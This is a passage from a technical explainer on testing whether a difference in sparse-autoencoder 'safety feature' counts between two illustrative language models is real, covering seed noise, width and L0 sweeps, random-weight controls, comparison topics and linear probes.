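The gap of 10 is about 3.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17, so seed noise would not easily explain it. With one SAE per model, the analyst could have found anything from a lead of 3 for A to a lead of 22 for B. Distinguishing a smaller gap from seed noise would require more seeds. For example, a gap of 5 would be twice its standard error only with about eight SAEs per model.

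This calculation covers only the variation between seeds. Within each study, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, trained their SAEs on the same text in the same order, so changing the text as well might increase the spread.

The subject model's training also adds variation. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their seeds, then fitted an SAE to each. The typical latent in one SAE had an activity correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They suggest that the weaker matches could reflect different splitting or real differences between the models. An analyst would need several models of each size to claim that larger models have more safety features, and not just that B has more than A.

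### Sweeping width and L0

Suppose doubling the width of A's SAEs raises their mean count from 43 to 65. That increase of 22 is more than twice the gap between the models. If the count grows steadily with width, a dictionary only about 42% wider would raise A's count to 53. B's lead could therefore come from a slightly more detailed dictionary, even though both have 16,384 latents. Training more seeds wouldn't rule this out, because it reduces random variation without changing the effect of width.

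The gap counts as evidence about the models only if it keeps its sign across matched widths. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| Width | Model A | Model B, if the lead persists | Model B, if the lead reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 28 | 35 | 38 |
| 16,384 | 43 | 53 | 53 |
| 32,768 | 65 | 79 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 98 | 117 | 82 |

If B leads at all four widths, the choice of width doesn't explain the direction of the difference. If A overtakes B at a width of 65,536, neither model has more safety features in general, and the analyst should report the counts at each width without ranking the models. The lead should also hold when the SAEs have equal reconstruction error, since comparing them at equal width can favour one model.

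The same test applies to L0, because a lower L0 tends to increase splitting. An analyst might try half and double the original value. With three widths, three values of L0 and five seeds for each combination, two models would need 90 SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a training time of about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each SAE on Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3 8B. At that rate, the full set would take one processor 45 days. Using five seeds for the central combination of width and L0, and one for each of the others, would reduce this to 26 SAEs and 13 days.

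The lower-compute plan makes individual comparisons less reliable. In the example, the difference between one SAE for A and one for B has a standard deviation of about 7. Even if B's true lead were 10 at every setting, about 8% of single comparisons would put A ahead. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence against the lead, but a lead that shrinks steadily as dictionary width increases is a more serious problem.

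### Repeating the count on a model with random weights

Some latents that look related to safety could come from the text alone. A token such as "bomb" enters a language model as the same list of numbers, called its embedding, wherever it appears, so an SAE could learn a latent for it even if the model's layers had learned nothing. An analyst can estimate how many such latents a counting rule accepts by replacing the model's weights with random ones, training a new SAE on the resulting activations and repeating the count.

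Bricken and colleagues used this control on their one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report that scores for automatic labels clearly separated the trained model from the random one in that experiment. They then tried the control on larger models, from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used several versions of each model:

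- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A model with new random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network. One version also randomized the embeddings, while another kept the trained ones.
- The trained model with a fresh random embedding each time a token appeared, so that the same word no longer had a consistent input.

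To score a label, they gave it to a language model with text in which some tokens were marked, and asked the model whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the smaller Pythia models, labels from random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with the one-layer result. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Labels for the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance, so this method does give low scores when there is little to describe.

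The latents differed more between trained and random models than their scores did. Latents in later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high label scores don't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

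Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They argue that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and already tied to particular words, so an SAE can find interpretable latents without depending much on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues later took their stability test, which checks whether latents recur between seeds, and repeated it on a random version of GPT-2. The share of stable latents collapsed even though some labels still scored highly, so the test can expose a problem that label scores miss.

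Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the subject model. In one version, training could move each decoder direction only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on finding individual latents that match known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72). If a restricted SAE produced just as high a count of safety features, the count would be poor evidence that training the directions found safety concepts.

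In the invented comparison, suppose random versions of A and B give 9 and 11 safety latents. Most of the original counts of 43 and 53 then depend on what the models learned. If the random versions give 36 and 45 instead, most of the gap exists without any training. The larger model might have more room to represent different words separately, or the rule might accept too many latents for individual words.

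Subtracting the random count from the trained one is unreliable because the two dictionaries contain different latents. A trained model's SAE may have replaced several latents for individual words with one for a broader idea. It would be better to examine which latents the rule accepted in the random model and tighten the rule, for example by requiring a latent to fire on many different words for the same harm. The control works only for rules based on labels or activity. A model with random weights doesn't refuse requests, so an analyst can't find its refusal features by removing latents until it complies.

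Keeping the trained embeddings makes the check stricter. Embeddings contain some learned information about meaning, so the remaining difference comes from the layers above them. The analyst should report which version of the control they used.

### Counting unrelated concepts

A larger dictionary increases the number of latents for many concepts, as the base64 and San Francisco examples showed. If B also has more latents than A for cooking and geography, its higher safety count may be part of a general difference between the models or their SAEs. The table compares two possible results for the invented models.

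| Concepts | Model A | Model B, if the rise is general | Model B, if it is specific to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 43 | 53 | 53 |
| Cooking | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Geography | 150 | 186 | 147 |

In the general case, all three counts rise by 23% or 24%, so the analyst can't attribute the increase in safety features to safety training or to a particular focus on deception. The rise could still reflect a real difference between the models, since a more capable model could represent more concepts of every kind. In the other case, cooking rises by only 3% and geography falls slightly, which makes a general effect of the dictionary less likely.

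Cooking and geography may be poor comparisons if they are much more common in the text than deception. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A safety count might therefore rise faster than a cooking count just because the larger dictionary has started to cover rarer concepts.

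The analyst should choose comparison topics that are about as common and as broad as the safety concepts, and count their latents by the same kind of rule. For example, the analyst could compare latents for tax law, gardening and sailing with latents for fraud, weapons and self-harm. Around 20 topics would give a better idea of the normal range than two. If the number of latents rises by less than 10% for 15 of the 20 topics and by 25% or more for the other five, a 23% increase in safety latents isn't unusual.

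Seed noise affects this comparison too. In the example, B's safety count is 1.23 times A's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.06 to 1.43. If tax law has a ratio of 1.10, the data don't show that safety grew more. The analyst should calculate all the ratios from the same sets of SAEs to test the differences between topics directly.

### Reaching a verdict

The gap between A and B is larger than the variation between seeds but smaller than the effect of doubling the dictionary width, so the comparison is still unresolved. If B stays ahead at every matched width, the gap is evidence that the models differ. It is evidence of a difference specific to safety only if the last two checks also succeed.

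| Failed check | What the failure means | What the analyst can still report |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is within seed noise | Either model could have more, or there are too few SAEs to tell | "We found no clear difference", with the confidence interval |
| The sign changes with width or L0 | The ranking depends on how finely the SAEs divide concepts | The counts at each setting, without ranking the models |
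| Random models give a similar gap | The text, the architecture or the rule could produce most of it | "B's SAEs have more latents that meet this rule", without attributing them to learning |
| Unrelated concepts rise as much | The models or SAEs differ in general | "B has more latents for most of the topics we tested, including safety" |

If the gap passes every check, the claim should still include the conditions under which it holds, as in "Under this rule, at the middle layer and on this text, B's SAEs had about 23% more safety latents than A's. B led at all four widths and all three values of L0. Random versions of the models had few such latents, and counts for 20 comparison topics rose by 2% on average." Saying only that "B has 23% more safety features" omits these conditions and treats an estimate for one rule as a property of the model.

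Checking a second seed first saves work if the original gap disappears, because there is then little reason to train SAEs for random models. An analyst should also choose the counting rule, widths and comparison topics before seeing any totals. Otherwise it would be easy to keep changing them until a difference appeared.

### Questions to ask about a published count

Most of these checks exist as separate studies of SAEs, but there seems to be no published comparison of safety counts in two language models that uses all of them. A reader should ask:

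- How many SAEs did the researchers train for each model, and how much did the counts vary? A single SAE per model gives no estimate of seed noise.
- Did the seeds change only the starting weights, or the training text as well?
- Does the same model lead at other widths and values of L0, and when the SAEs have equal error?
- How many latents pass the same rule in a model with random weights?
- How much did counts for equally common, unrelated concepts change?
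- Did the researchers choose the rule before they saw the totals?
- Can readers inspect the accepted latents, including their weaker examples and the text on which they should have fired but didn't?

If a paper compares two models using one SAE each and no width sweep, its numbers describe only those two dictionaries. They may still be useful for finding latents to study, but they can't support a ranking of the models.

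### Checking the result without an SAE

The linear probes suggested earlier for kinds of fraud can also check a count. They use the subject model's activations directly, so SAE width, L0 and splitting don't affect them. For a concept such as blackmail, the analyst trains a probe on each model to tell sentences about blackmail from similar sentences that don't involve it.

Probes are a strong alternative when the concept is known in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) summarizes work in which logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, beat probes built from SAE latents. This held when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. The paper also cites a Google DeepMind report with a similar result on a safety-related task.

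Suppose B's SAEs have a blackmail latent in all five runs and A's have none. If A's probe scores 94% on new sentences and B's scores 95%, that would point to the SAEs as the cause. If A's probe scores only 61% and B's scores 94%, that would support a real difference between the models, at least at this layer and for these sentences.

Equal scores near 100% are less informative because the sentences may be too easy. A probe could identify blackmail from words such as "photos" and "pay" without any representation of a threat. Harder examples would use the same words in innocent requests for payment. Running the probe on a model with random weights would show how much of its score comes from the words alone. If the models' activations differ in size, the analyst should also check that the model with larger activations doesn't score better just because its probe has more weights to fit.

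A probe tests a distinction that the analyst has already named, so the number of successful probes depends on the analyst's list of concepts. Probes therefore can't confirm that a model has 43 or 53 safety features, and they would miss an unexpected form of deception.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, and Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the weak end of their scale of evidence. For stronger evidence, the analyst could reduce the activations along the blackmail probe's direction and see whether the model stops recognizing or refusing blackmail requests. As a control, the analyst could make equally strong reductions along random directions.
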